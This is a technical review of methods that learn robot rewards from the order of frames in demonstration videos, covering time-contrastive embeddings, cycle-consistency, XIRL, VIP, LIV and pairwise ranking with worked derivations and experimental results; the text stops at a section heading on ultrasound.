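# Learning rewards from the order of frames in a demonstration

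## Why the order of frames can stand in for a reward

Techniques that learn rewards from frame order turn a demonstration into feedback for a robot practising the same task. A demonstration is a recording of a task from its start to a successful finish, often video alone, without the actions that produced it. The early frames show the task undone and the last frames show it done, so a frame's position in the video is a rough label of progress, available without anyone having to label it by hand. A model trained on these labels gives each new observation a progress score, which the robot can use as a reward. This can fail because later frames don't always show more progress, or because the robot learns to raise the score without doing the task.

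### Reinforcement learning and rare rewards

The robot practises by reinforcement learning, in which an agent (here the robot's control program) tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. The terms used here come from the chapters *Introduction* and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook (2018). At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action using a rule called the policy. One step later it receives the reward, a single number. Later rewards usually count for less in the agent's total. With a discount factor γ (gamma) of 0.9, each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. A γ of 1 means no discounting.

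The easiest reward to specify is 1 for finishing the task and 0 for everything else, but agents learn slowly from it. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains, all failed attempts have the same total, so the agent has nothing to guide its search until it happens to succeed. A robot that almost got the plug into the socket scores the same as one that never moved. After a success, the agent still has to work out which of several hundred actions deserved the credit. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that a success signal cannot separate a step that advances the task from one that undoes earlier work. Even a robot that sometimes succeeds may not get better. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a maze robot that earns 1 for escaping, without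 discounting, and never improves, because an hour of wandering followed by an escape earns as much as the direct route.

A reward can be learned from demonstrations instead of written by hand. The classic approach, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Many functions fit, including useless ones such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any demonstration look optimal. The usual remedy is to assume that the probability of a demonstrator following a path rises exponentially with the path's total reward. Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, object that this treats whatever appears often as valuable, even though someone searching for a tumour with an ultrasound probe spends much of the recording looking at the wrong tissue.

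### Comparisons that nobody had to label

In a video of someone closing a drawer, the later of two randomly chosen frames almost certainly shows the drawer further closed. Any two frames from the same successful demonstration therefore form a comparison with a known answer, without anyone having to label them. A video of n frames contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a thirty-second clip at ten frames a second yields 44,850 comparisons.

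*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) trains a score on such comparisons, a method called pairwise ranking. Other researchers instead train a model to predict normalized time, a frame's position in its demonstration as a fraction from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. According to Zhang and colleagues, this kind of temporal structure is the most common source of progress labels in pipelines that use no human annotation.

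This approach relies on the monotonicity assumption, that true progress never falls from one frame of a successful demonstration to the next. Yang and colleagues adopt it explicitly, on the premise that their demonstrations are optimal. The training labels require a stronger assumption, that progress always rises. If a demonstrator pauses, progress can stay the same, but the labels still rank the end of the pause above its beginning, which has no basis in the task. Normalized time is stricter still, because it assigns the same amount of progress to every second of the video. Burke and colleagues start from a weaker premise, that a later state is usually better, and build a ranking model that tolerates exceptions.

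*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, which learns from a ranking of whole demonstrations rather than of the frames within one. It takes attempts that a person or some other signal has sorted from worst to best, and fits a reward whose sum over an attempt is larger for the better ones. Frame order needs no sorting and can work from good demonstrations alone, but then it provides no examples of an attempt going wrong. T-REX also learns a reward to add up over time, whereas frame order yields a score that compares single moments.

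### Reward, value and progress

The literature often conflates reward, value and progress. Reward is what the agent receives at one step. The value function gives the total future reward expected from a state, with later rewards discounted. Progress is how much of the task is done.

A robot is holding a plug a centimetre from its socket, and it gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Its reward at this moment is 0, while its progress is perhaps 95%. The value depends on what the robot will do next, so it is close to 1 if the policy reliably inserts the plug from there and close to 0 if the policy always drops it. Progress is the same in either case because it depends on the state of the task.

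*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) most plainly equates value with progress. Because rewards and values are hard to define across many kinds of robot task, it adopts task progress as a "popular universal notion of value" and sets the value of frame t in an expert video of T frames to t/T. *ROVER* (2025) does the same. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), the "value function" is also an estimate of current progress, with t/T as its target except around retries. The usage has still not settled. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, uses "value model" for both reward and progress models, and needs a separate adapter for each model's output to compare them.

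The fraction t/T is a value in the strict sense if the reward is 1 for finishing, with a penalty of 1/T per step and no discounting. With T − t steps to go, the value is then 1 − (T − t)/T, which equals t/T. But T is the length of one particular recording, so a slow demonstration implies a smaller penalty per step than a quick one. No single reward function fits both, and the same state can have two different "values".

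### When value rises along a demonstration

Frame order can still be a sound guide to value if value at least rises during a good demonstration. Whether it rises depends on the reward, and a short derivation shows how.

Suppose that the world is deterministic, so that an action in a given state always has the same result, and that the demonstrator acts optimally. Write sₜ for the state at step t, rₜ for the reward that follows the action taken there, and V for the value under the optimal policy. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that comes after it:

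V(sₜ) = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)

This is the Bellman equation, the basic identity of reinforcement learning, in its simplest form. Solving for the next value gives V(sₜ₊₁) = (V(sₜ) − rₜ)/γ. That is larger than V(sₜ) exactly when

rₜ < (1 − γ)V(sₜ)

When γ is below 1, a constant reward of c per step, forever, is worth c/(1 − γ). So (1 − γ)V(sₜ) on the right-hand side is the constant reward per step that would be worth as much as all the rewards still to come. Value rises on a step when the reward is below this level and falls when it is above.

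With a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 before it, the value ahead is positive at every earlier step, so the condition holds. A state k steps from the goal has value γᵏ⁻¹. For γ = 0.9, that is about 0.39 at ten steps, 0.66 at five and 1 at one step. After the goal, the value drops to zero because the episode is over. The value rises along the path only because of discounting. If γ is 1, every state on the path has the same value, 1, which is another form of the maze robot's problem.

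A reward of −1 per step also gives a value that rises towards the end, with or without discounting. Without discounting, a state k steps from the end has value −k, so the value rises linearly, by one per step. The goal-only value rises more and more steeply towards the end. Both values put the frames in the same order. Comparing two frames gives only their order, so the size of the gaps between values has to come from another source.

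Suppose the agent instead earns 1 for every step of an undiscounted episode. The condition for value to rise becomes rₜ < 0, which is never met. A state with k steps left is worth k, so value falls steadily to zero. Pole balancing, a textbook problem, has this form of reward, since the agent earns 1 for each step that the pole stays upright. In an episode of fixed length, the last frame of a perfect performance has the lowest value. Rewards of this kind are ordinary. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the goal-only reward and a uniform non-zero reward per step as its two test cases.

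The third result contradicts a step in *Rank2Reward*. Yang and colleagues assume that the true reward is above some positive number in every state, and infer that the value of an optimal policy keeps rising. A positive reward at every step does not imply this, and without discounting it implies that the value falls. The error matters little for their method, because the ranking never uses the positive reward and requires only that progress increase over time. For tasks that consist of reaching an end state, a goal-only reward or a penalty per step would give a rising value. This justification for using frame order does not extend to tasks that consist of keeping something going.

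The derivation also assumed that the environment is deterministic and the demonstrator is optimal. If transitions are random, the Bellman equation holds only on average, and an unlucky transition can lower the value even under an optimal policy. A demonstrator's mistake can lower it even in a deterministic environment.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers in video recognition were sorting frames by time before roboticists took up the idea. In *Rank Pooling for Action Recognition*, Fernando, Gavves and colleagues (2015) wanted a compact description of how a video changes as it runs. They observed that people perform an action at very different speeds but usually in the same order. For each video, they fitted a linear function whose output increases from frame to frame, then used its coefficients as a summary from which a classifier could recognize the action. The survey *A Comprehensive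 Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (2020) traces a line of work to this method. The fitted function was not yet a reward, because it was specific to one video and a robot needs a single function that can score new frames.

*Action Recognition with Dynamic Image Networks* (2016) also gave an early sign that frames are harder to order when an action repeats. Across 3,783 clips of human activities, rank pooling put 95.5% of frame pairs in the right order. For push-ups, it ordered 82.5% correctly, since a person halfway through the third push-up looks much like the same person halfway through the ninth.

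*Am I Done?* (Becattini, Uricchio and colleagues, 2017) moved from the order of frames to how much of an action is complete. It introduced the task of predicting an action's progress while the action is still under way, and defined progress as the fraction of the action's duration that has passed. Existing datasets already marked when actions start and end, so the labels required no new annotation. One motivating example was a robot that has to time its part of a handshake.

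*Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (de Boer et al., 2023) later tested three published methods and two simpler networks on three sets of real videos. On two of the sets, most networks did at least as well when random noise replaced the images. No network beat a baseline that only counted frames, except on videos of gallbladder surgery, where two did slightly better. The networks did use the images in a synthetic dataset where a progress bar filled up on screen. So the method can work when the images visibly show progress in the task, but a low error on normalized time doesn't prove that a model has learned anything about the task.

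Angelov, Hristov and colleagues (2019) applied a score of this kind to a physical robot in *Composing Diverse Policies for Temporally Extended Tasks*. They gave the first image of each demonstration a score of 0 and the last a score of 1, assumed that the score never decreases in between, and trained a network on only five demonstrations of a two-armed robot fitting a gear onto a peg. They used the network for planning, not as a reward for reinforcement learning. The robot already had controllers for picking up the gear, moving it and inserting it. At each decision, a planner used learned models to predict the result of running each controller for ten steps, then ran the one whose predicted result scored highest. The robot completed the assembly in 10 out of 10 attempts, against 1 in 10 for scripted motion planning alone, which kept failing at the insertion.

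That is good evidence that the score could put three stages in order, but weak evidence that it would work as a reward, because no policy trained against it. Training might have led a policy into states where the score was wrong. There were also hints that the score was fragile, since it wavered during the insertion and varied with the camera. In a simulated test, errors in the score reduced the planner's performance more than errors in the predicted movements did.

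Burke and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the gear experiment, later criticized its "rigid assumption of linearly increasing reward". They compared linear labels with pairwise ranking in a small grid world, learning from five demonstrations at a time. When the demonstrators walked straight to the goal, policies trained on the linear reward earned an average of 7.39, and those trained on the pairwise reward earned 9.51. When the demonstrators had to explore first, the averages were 2.77 and 7.42. Results varied a lot from trial to trial, but the second gap is large. Part of the reason is probably that t/T can give the same cell different labels in different demonstrations. The demonstrations began at random places, so a cell two steps from the goal gets a label of 0 in a demonstration that starts there and a label close to 1 in a longer one that passes through it. Comparisons within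 each demonstration avoid this conflict, because both demonstrations rank the cells nearer the goal higher.

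## Image embeddings trained on time, and distance to the goal as reward

The gear-assembly network of Angelov and colleagues and the ranking model of Burke and colleagues both turned a frame directly into a score. Other methods first use a neural network to convert the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it as a point in a space, typically with between 32 and about 1,000 dimensions. Training uses the timing of frames to decide which images should lie close together. The reward is then a distance in that space, either to the matching frame of a demonstration or to an image of the finished task.

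### Following a demonstration frame by frame

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained such an embedding so that a robot could imitate a person pouring a drink. Training takes images in threes: an anchor, a positive that should lie near the anchor, and a negative that should lie farther away. If f(x) is the embedding of image x, the three are in the right arrangement when

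‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² + α < ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖²

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and α is a margin, set to 0.2 in these experiments. The triplet loss is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right, or zero if the left side is not larger. Training reduces this loss over many triplets.

In the multi-view version, two people with smartphones film the same action from different angles. The anchor and the positive are images of the same instant from the two cameras, and the negative comes from a nearby moment in the same recording as the anchor. The positive looks less like the anchor than the negative does, so a low loss requires features that don't depend on the camera angle but do change over time, such as the tilt of the bottle or the amount of liquid in the cup. The single-view version uses one camera, with positives within 0.2 seconds of the anchor and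 negatives more than 0.4 seconds away.

For the reward, Sermanet and colleagues recorded one video of a person pouring. Write vₜ for the embedding of its frame t and wₜ for the embedding of the robot's camera image at step t. The reward at step t is

R = −a‖wₜ − vₜ‖² − b√(c + ‖wₜ − vₜ‖²)

where a and b are weights and c is a small constant. The squared term dominates when the robot is far from the demonstration and gives large corrections early in training. The square-root term matters more when the two nearly match, which helps with precision at the end. The robot earns the most by looking, at every step, the way the demonstrator looked at that same step.

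The researchers trained the embedding for the pouring task on about an hour of video. A third of it showed people pouring, a third showed people handling cups in other ways, including tipping them over, and a third showed robot arms. A real robot arm with seven joints then poured beads instead of liquid, and the researchers weighed what landed in the cup. With the multi-view embedding, the robot poured consistently after 10 rounds of training with 10 rollouts each. With a different demonstration video, it took 20 rounds. The robot failed with the single-view embedding, with an embedding trained to detect shuffled frames, and with features from an ordinary image classifier. In simulation, an arm learned to reach for a plate, grasp it and carry it to a second dish rack in 10 rounds of 10 rollouts.

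This is stronger evidence than the gear-assembly result, because the policy trained against the learned reward and a scale measured the outcome. But the result seems to depend on the second camera, which ordinary video lacks. In a separate test, Sermanet and colleagues matched each frame of one pouring video to its nearest neighbour in another and measured how far the match was from the right moment, as a share of the segment's length. The error was 28.1% for random matching, 25.8% for the single-view embedding and 18.8% for the multi-view embedding. Matches made with the multi-view embedding were wrong about whether the hand was touching the container in 7.8% of cases, but wrong about whether the receiving cup held any liquid in 31.5%, slightly worse than the shuffled-frames embedding at 28.0%.

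### Aligning the frames of different videos

A frame-by-frame reward also requires the robot to keep the demonstrator's pace. If the robot does everything correctly but starts a second late, the reward compares every frame with the wrong one. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to match the stages of two videos that run at different speeds, without labels showing which frames correspond.

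Their training signal is a round trip between two videos of the same action:

1. Take frame i of the first video, with embedding uᵢ, and measure its distance to every frame vⱼ of the second video.
2. Average the second video's embeddings, giving frame j a weight proportional to exp(−‖uᵢ − vⱼ‖²). Nearby frames dominate the average, which acts as a "soft" nearest neighbour.
3. Measure the distance from this average to every frame of the first video, and compute weights βₖ in the same way.
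4. The average frame number μ = Σ βₖk is where the trip lands. The frame is cycle-consistent if μ equals i.

The loss is (i − μ)²/σ² + λ log σ, where σ² is the variance of the return weights around μ and λ sets how strongly training favours a narrow spread. If the liquid starts to flow in frame 30 of one video and frame 55 of a slower one, the trip should go from 30 to about 55 and back to 30. An embedding that ignores time fails because every trip then lands in the middle of the first video. An embedding that relies on details found in only one of the videos also fails. The useful features are those that change during the action in the same way in both videos, such as the stage of the task.

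Dwibedi and colleagues tested the embeddings on pouring and on 13 sports and exercise movements. They fitted a linear function from the embedding to progress, which they defined by the time between a frame and labelled key events, and measured the share of variation in progress that it explained. With networks trained from scratch, cycle-consistency explained 78% on pouring and 54% on the movements, compared with 61% and 43% for single-view time-contrastive training. The advantage disappeared when both started from a network pretrained to classify images (80% against 81% on pouring, and 67% against 68% on the movements). Training with both losses together raised the figure for pouring to 83%. The two losses seem to complement each other, since the time-contrastive loss separates moments within a video and cycle-consistency matches moments across videos.

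### One reward for different bodies

Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, turned this alignment into a reward for a robot whose body differs from the demonstrator's. Their example is putting five pens in a cup. A human hand can scoop up all five, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time, so the gripper has no reason to match the hand frame by frame. They instead embedded the last frame of every demonstration and averaged the results into a single goal point g. The reward in state s is

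r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖²/κ

where φ(s) is the embedding of the current image and κ is the average distance from the first frame of a demonstration to g. This puts the reward near −1 at the start and near 0 at the end. It contains no time index, so a slow robot and a fast one get the same reward in the same state.

The distance can carry over to a new body because the round trips in training run between videos of different bodies. The positions of the objects help to find the corresponding moment in another body's video, while features peculiar to one body don't. Averaging the final frames also reduces the effect of details specific to one body's last pose.

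The main test was a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent sweeps three pieces of debris into a target zone. Zakka and colleagues built four agents, three sticks of different lengths and a gripper, and collected 1,000 demonstrations for each. The long stick could sweep all the debris at once and needed 48 steps on average, while the gripper needed 111. In each of four experiments, they trained the embedding on three of the agents and then used it to train a policy for the fourth. Policies learned better from distance to the goal in this embedding than from the other learned rewards, which included a classifier for final frames and the same distance in a single-view time-contrastive embedding. Learning was also at least as efficient as with the simulator's own reward, the fraction of debris in the zone at the end.

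They also trained the embedding on real videos of people pushing an object and used it to train a simulated robot arm. The arm learned faster than with a success-only reward or with an earlier method that requires people to pair human and robot frames. They copied the earlier method's results from its publication, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between the sticks. They trained the policies only in simulation. In both tasks, the policies received exact object positions as input, and images were used only to compute the reward.

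The reward also gave sensible partial credit in a few recorded failures. In a task that involved moving pens into a mug and then into a glass, stopping after the mug earned about half the reward of a full success. When a robot arm hit a drawer instead of opening it, the reward still rose as the arm approached.

*Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) uses the same scaled distance to a goal built from final frames, but with a different embedding. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) addresses demonstrations that vary in quality and may not finish the task. The formula does not handle these demonstrations because the last frame of a failed attempt represents the goal poorly.

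### Distance as a count of remaining steps

XIRL uses the goal only after training, when it averages the embeddings of the final frames. *VIP* (Value-Implicit Pre-training; Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) builds the goal into the training loss. It starts from a reward of −1 for every step before the goal and 0 at the goal, and from a goal-conditioned value function, which gives the value of a state for any given goal. Under this reward, the value is the negative of the discounted number of steps left. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it is −1 one step from the goal, about −4.1 five steps away and about −6.5 ten steps away.

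VIP sets this value equal to the negative of an embedding distance. Write d(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ for the distance from image o to the goal image g, and o′ for the frame that follows o. The Bellman equation, V(o) = −1 + γV(o′), becomes

d(o) = 1 + γd(o′)

Each frame should be one step farther from the goal than the next, after discounting. To train towards this, the researchers cut a stretch out of a video, treat its first frame o₀ as the start and its last frame as the goal, and pick two consecutive frames o and o′ in between. The loss over many such samples is

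(1 − γ) · E[d(o₀)] + log E[exp(1 + γd(o′) − d(o))]

where E means the average. The first term pulls the first frame towards the goal. The second term grows quickly when d(o) is smaller than 1 + γd(o′), that is, when a frame lies too close to the goal for the number of steps still to go. Between them, they make the distances as short as the step count allows. (The final formula in *VIP* gives the two distances in the exponential the opposite signs, which would make the distance grow towards the goal. The signs above follow from the derivation in the same paper.)

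The loss doesn't include actions, so any video of people doing things on purpose can serve as training data. Ma and colleagues derive the loss from the problem of finding the best policy for the people in the videos. Nobody recorded those people's actions, but the problem has an equivalent "dual" form that involves only values and pairs of consecutive frames.

They prove that the distance to the goal falls at every step of an optimal path, assuming that the world is deterministic and that some embedding reproduces the true value function exactly. The second assumption can't hold in general, because straight-line distance is the same in both directions, while the number of steps often isn't. Breaking an egg into a bowl takes a second, for example, but can't be undone in any number of steps.

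The reward for a step is the reduction in distance:

R = d(oₜ) − d(oₜ₊₁)

This reward is positive when the robot gets closer to the goal image and negative when it moves away. Ma and colleagues connect this form to potential-based shaping, which adds a reward without changing the best policy. XIRL instead bases its reward on the robot's current distance from the goal.

VIP learns its embedding from about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person video of daily life, uses no robot data, and keeps the embedding fixed afterwards. A user specifies a task with a picture of the desired result. The simulated tests covered 12 kitchen tasks, each from three camera angles. A planner tried out sequences of actions in the simulator and kept those with the highest reward. With the VIP reward, it succeeded in about 30% of cases, and in 44% when it could try more sequences. With the other embeddings,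 more search often made results worse, because the planner found images that scored well but had nothing to do with the task. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 40% of cases with the VIP reward, and solved none of the tasks with a reward given only for success.

For the real-robot test, the researchers collected about 20 demonstrations of each of four tasks, this time with the actions recorded. They compared plain imitation with a version that gives more weight to actions that earned more reward. They also compared VIP with R3M, an embedding trained on the same first-person videos with a time-contrastive loss and text descriptions. The table gives success rates over 10 rollouts.

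| Task | VIP, weighted by reward | VIP, plain imitation | R3M, weighted by reward | R3M, plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Push bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Place melon | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The gain from weighting is large on every task, even allowing for the small sample of 10 rollouts per cell. It shows that the VIP reward can pick out the useful moments in good demonstrations, which is easier than guiding a robot that practises on its own and reaches unfamiliar states. VIP also needed a broad range of training videos. When the researchers trained it from scratch on only the 20 demonstrations, the robot failed every time, usually because a safety check stopped it.

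### Goals in words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, short for Language-Image Value learning, extended VIP so that a user can describe the goal in a sentence. LIV has a second network that embeds text in the same space as images. The starting point is CLIP, a widely used model trained on captioned pictures so that an image and its caption lie close together. LIV's loss adds two parts, VIP's loss for image goals and a contrastive loss that matches the last frame of each video with its description. For a last frame g and a description l, the contrastive part is

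−log ( exp(cos(g, l)) / E[exp(cos(g′, l))] )

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, a measure of how closely their directions agree, and g′ ranges over the last frames of the videos in the sample. It is low when the description fits its own video's final frame better than it fits the others.

The two parts are closely related mathematically. Applying VIP's loss with a text goal to a "video" that only repeats its final frame gives this contrastive loss plus a constant, so matching images to captions is, in this sense, a special case of VIP. The reward is again the change from one step to the next, now in the image's similarity to the sentence.

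Ma and colleagues trained LIV on 90,000 segments of kitchen video, then plotted the distance to the goal over the course of videos of robots, which were absent from its training data. The distance generally fell as the task progressed. In one video, of a robot putting a hat on a bottle, it rose for a while in the middle, when the robot lifted the hat higher than necessary. If LIV had learned only to estimate elapsed time, the distance would not have risen there.

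Falling curves on a few videos did not guarantee a useful reward. When a planner used the pre-trained model's reward, it succeeded in 1.3% of attempts in the simulated kitchen and 29.7% on Meta-World, another set of simulated manipulation tasks. After further training on video from each simulator, the success rates rose to 20.0% and 55.2%. Ma and colleagues attributed the low initial rates to the difference between real and simulated images. The choice of loss also mattered. After further training, CLIP reached 15.2% and 45.3% with LIV's loss, but only 3.2% and 30.7% with its own, which uses only the last frame of each video. The strongest of the other rewards came fairly close to LIV, at 16.8% in the kitchen and 47.9% on Meta-World.

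### Does the embedding contain a direction?

In *Rank2Reward*, Yang and colleagues object that the space learned by a time-contrastive network "does not contain any notion of progress towards achieving a goal". They argue that the loss places neighbouring frames close together, but a robot can't tell from distance in the space whether it is approaching the goal or moving away from it. They add that the method depends on keeping in time with one particular demonstration.

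Playing every training video backwards would give the same triplets and the same loss, so the loss cannot distinguish doing a task from undoing it. A low loss also doesn't ensure that the distance to the last frame shrinks over time. Suppose an embedding spaces the frames of a five-second video evenly around three-quarters of a circle. Frames less than 0.2 seconds apart are always closer together than frames more than 0.4 seconds apart, so the single-view loss is zero if the circle is large enough. But the first frame is about 1.4 radii from the last, while the frame a third of the way through is 2 radii from the last. A robot rewarded for closeness to the last frame would therefore lose reward by carrying out the first third of the task.

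The pouring robot avoided this problem because its reward never used the distance to the last frame. The reward took its direction from the frame number in the demonstration, which made it depend on timing. Yang and colleagues also criticize this dependence.

Cycle-consistency has the same gap as the time-contrastive loss. If the embeddings of every video of the task lie along the same three-quarter circle, the round trips return to where they began, even though the distance to the end grows before it shrinks. XIRL removes the need for timing, but nothing in its training makes the distance to the average final frame shrink steadily. The distance did shrink steadily in experiments, on the sweeping task and in a handful of real videos, but it might not on a task where the beginning looks more like the end than the middle does.

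The objection does not apply to VIP, because its loss ties the distance from the goal frame to the number of steps left. LIV has the same term for image goals. For goals given in words, it relies on the description lying close to the right final image in the embedding. In both embeddings, the direction of progress depends on the goal the user supplies. That suits a model meant for many tasks, because opening a drawer is progress toward one goal and a loss of progress toward another.

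### Later comparisons

Time-contrastive training became the standard baseline for later methods. The LIV experiments combined it with CLIP's loss, but the two were hard to balance, since a weight of 0.5 worked best in the simulated kitchen and made training break down on Meta-World. Yang and colleagues compared their ranking reward with time-contrastive training in 2024. The comparisons with cycle-consistency, XIRL and VIP all used the single-view version, which had already failed on the pouring robot in 2017, so they provide little evidence of how the successful multi-view version would have done.

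The VIP paper mainly compares VIP with R3M, CLIP and several general-purpose image networks. The LIV paper mainly compares LIV with VIP, R3M, CLIP and LOREL, a classifier that predicts whether the change between two images completes a described task. Policies that imitate demonstrations did better with LIV's embeddings than with VIP's, in two simulators and on a real robot. The planning tests didn't include VIP because it can't accept a goal described in words.

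In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues place time-contrastive networks, VIP and LIV among the early studies, before systems that use large vision-language models to estimate progress. Researchers still pre-train embeddings on first-person video, mainly to give robot policies better visual input. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this pre-training as one of four current ways to learn from such video.

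## Ranking pairs of frames from the same demonstration

Pairwise ranking trains the progress score directly and doesn't need a goal image. Each training label records which of two frames came later, so the score distinguishes forward from backward progress, which distances in a time-contrastive or cycle-consistent embedding may not do. The label doesn't record how much progress was made between the two frames.

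### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers also use to train chatbots on people's preferences between two answers. If u(s) is the score of frame s, the model gives the probability that frame sᵢ ranks above frame sⱼ as

P(sᵢ above sⱼ) = exp(u(sᵢ)) / (exp(u(sᵢ)) + exp(u(sⱼ))) = σ(u(sᵢ) − u(sⱼ))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

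Training adjusts the scores to make the observed order probable. When sᵢ is the later frame, the cross-entropy loss for the pair is

−log σ(u(sᵢ) − u(sⱼ))

The loss is close to zero if the later frame is far ahead, and it grows roughly in line with the gap if the later frame is far behind. (One formula in the text of *Rank2Reward* has the two frames the wrong way round, but its training objective agrees with this loss.)

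Four frames of a drawer closing, A, B, C and D in that order, form six pairs. If their scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the three neighbouring pairs each have a score gap of 1 and a loss of 0.313. The pairs A–C and B–D each have a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.127, and A–D has a gap of 3 and a loss of 0.049. The average loss over the six pairs is 0.207. The table compares this with the average loss for other possible scores.

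| Scores of A, B, C, D | Average loss over the six pairs |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.693 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0.374 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.207 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0.070 |
| 0, 5, 10, 15 | 0.003 |
| 0, 5, 50, 55 | 0.002 |

Swapping the scores of B and C nearly doubles the loss, from 0.207 to 0.374, because the pair B–C now has a loss of 1.313. So the loss penalizes putting frames in the wrong order. But doubling every score cuts the loss by two-thirds without changing the order.

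### Why the sizes of the gaps mean little

If the scores already put every pair in the right order, multiplying them all by a number above 1 widens every gap and lowers the loss on every pair. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite set of scores minimizes the loss. The gaps a network ends up with depend on how long it trains, how strongly regularization (any technique that discourages extreme or overly detailed fits) limits the scores, and how differently the network represents the images.

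In the last two rows of the table, scores of 0, 5, 50 and 55 have a slightly lower loss than evenly spaced ones, but the drawer did not move nine times as far between B and C as between A and B. The zero point is arbitrary too, since adding the same constant to all four scores leaves the loss unchanged.

The gap between two images settles at a finite size only when their order varies between comparisons. If one kind of image comes later than another in a share q of their comparisons, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(q/(1 − q)), which is 2.2 for a share of 90% and 0 for 50%. This gap measures how reliably one image follows the other. A drawer that is 10% closed always comes before one that is 20% closed and before one that is fully closed, so neither gap has a limit.

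Pauses cause a related problem. Frame order never produces a tie, so if a network can tell two frames of a pause apart, by a moving shadow for example, the loss keeps widening the gap between their rewards. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains rewards for video generation, reports that the Bradley–Terry model often puts sizeable gaps between videos that people judged equally good. It adds ties to the model as a third possible outcome.

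The Bradley–Terry model also scores each item separately and then compares the scores. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model that compares whole videos of robots, instead shows both videos to one network and trains it to pick the better one. This raised a measure of how well it ranked attempts from 0.325 to 0.655. However, a robot in the middle of an attempt needs a score for its current state, which the Bradley–Terry model provides directly.

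### A reward that can dip

The probabilistic temporal ranking of Burke and colleagues uses the same probability for each comparison but adds a strong assumption about which images should score alike. It has three parts:

1. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, reduces each image to 16 numbers, x.
2. A Gaussian process assigns a reward r(x) to these numbers. It treats the rewards of all images as draws from one joint normal distribution, in which the rewards of similar images are strongly correlated.
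3. A noisy comparison puts the later image x₂ above the earlier image x₁ with probability σ(r(x₂) − r(x₁)).

The correlation between two rewards in the Gaussian process is (1 + √3·d/ℓ) exp(−√3·d/ℓ), where d is the distance between the compressed images and ℓ is a length that the model learns. The correlation is 0.48 when d = ℓ and 0.03 when d = 3ℓ. Far from any image in the demonstrations, the estimated reward returns to a neutral zero and its uncertainty grows. Each training image also has its own noise level. Fitting the model means finding rewards that make the observed order of the frames likely.

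The reward can fall during a demonstration when similar images have to share a reward. Burke and colleagues say that the noisy comparison allows this, but the noise isn't enough by itself. If every frame looked completely different from the rest, the best fit would still give each frame a higher reward than the one before it.

Suppose an ultrasound probe images the tumour at frame 40, loses it, and images it again from frame 81 to frame 100. An empty image at frame 60 is later than one image of the tumour and earlier than twenty others. If all 21 images of the tumour have the same reward, those comparisons alone put that reward log(20), about 3.0, above the reward of the empty image. The reward therefore drops from frame 40 to frame 60, even though the label for that pair ranks frame 60 higher.

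An experiment on the ultrasound images supports this explanation. Burke and colleagues also built a version with an ordinary neural network in place of the Gaussian process. When they trained it without the autoencoder, its reward rose almost without interruption and did about as well as linear labels.

The grid-world comparison with linear labels also included maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the standard approach that Burke and colleagues criticize. The table gives the average total reward for all three methods.

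| Demonstrations | Temporal ranking | Maximum entropy | Linear labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.51 | 9.58 | 7.39 |
| Exploration first | 7.42 | 3.31 | 2.77 |

The standard deviations are between 4 and 6, but each average covers 100 trials in each of 100 environments. Even if only the environments are independent, the standard errors are at most about 0.6. Ranking and maximum entropy therefore perform about equally well when demonstrators go straight to the goal, and ranking performs clearly better when they have to search. A demonstrator who has to search spends many steps in worthless cells, which raises the reward that maximum entropy estimates for those cells.

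The journal version, *Learning rewards from exploratory demonstrations using probabilistic temporal ranking* (2023), adds two methods that rank whole demonstrations. On the exploratory task, T-REX earned 0.42 and D-REX, which makes worse demonstrations by adding noise to the good ones, earned 0.49. The test was hard for T-REX because it had only five demonstrations to learn from, which Burke and colleagues ranked by length as a rough substitute for quality. T-REX did much better with more demonstrations and a mixture of direct and exploratory ones. Temporal ranking failed only when the demonstrations never reached the goal.

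### Finding a lump with ultrasound

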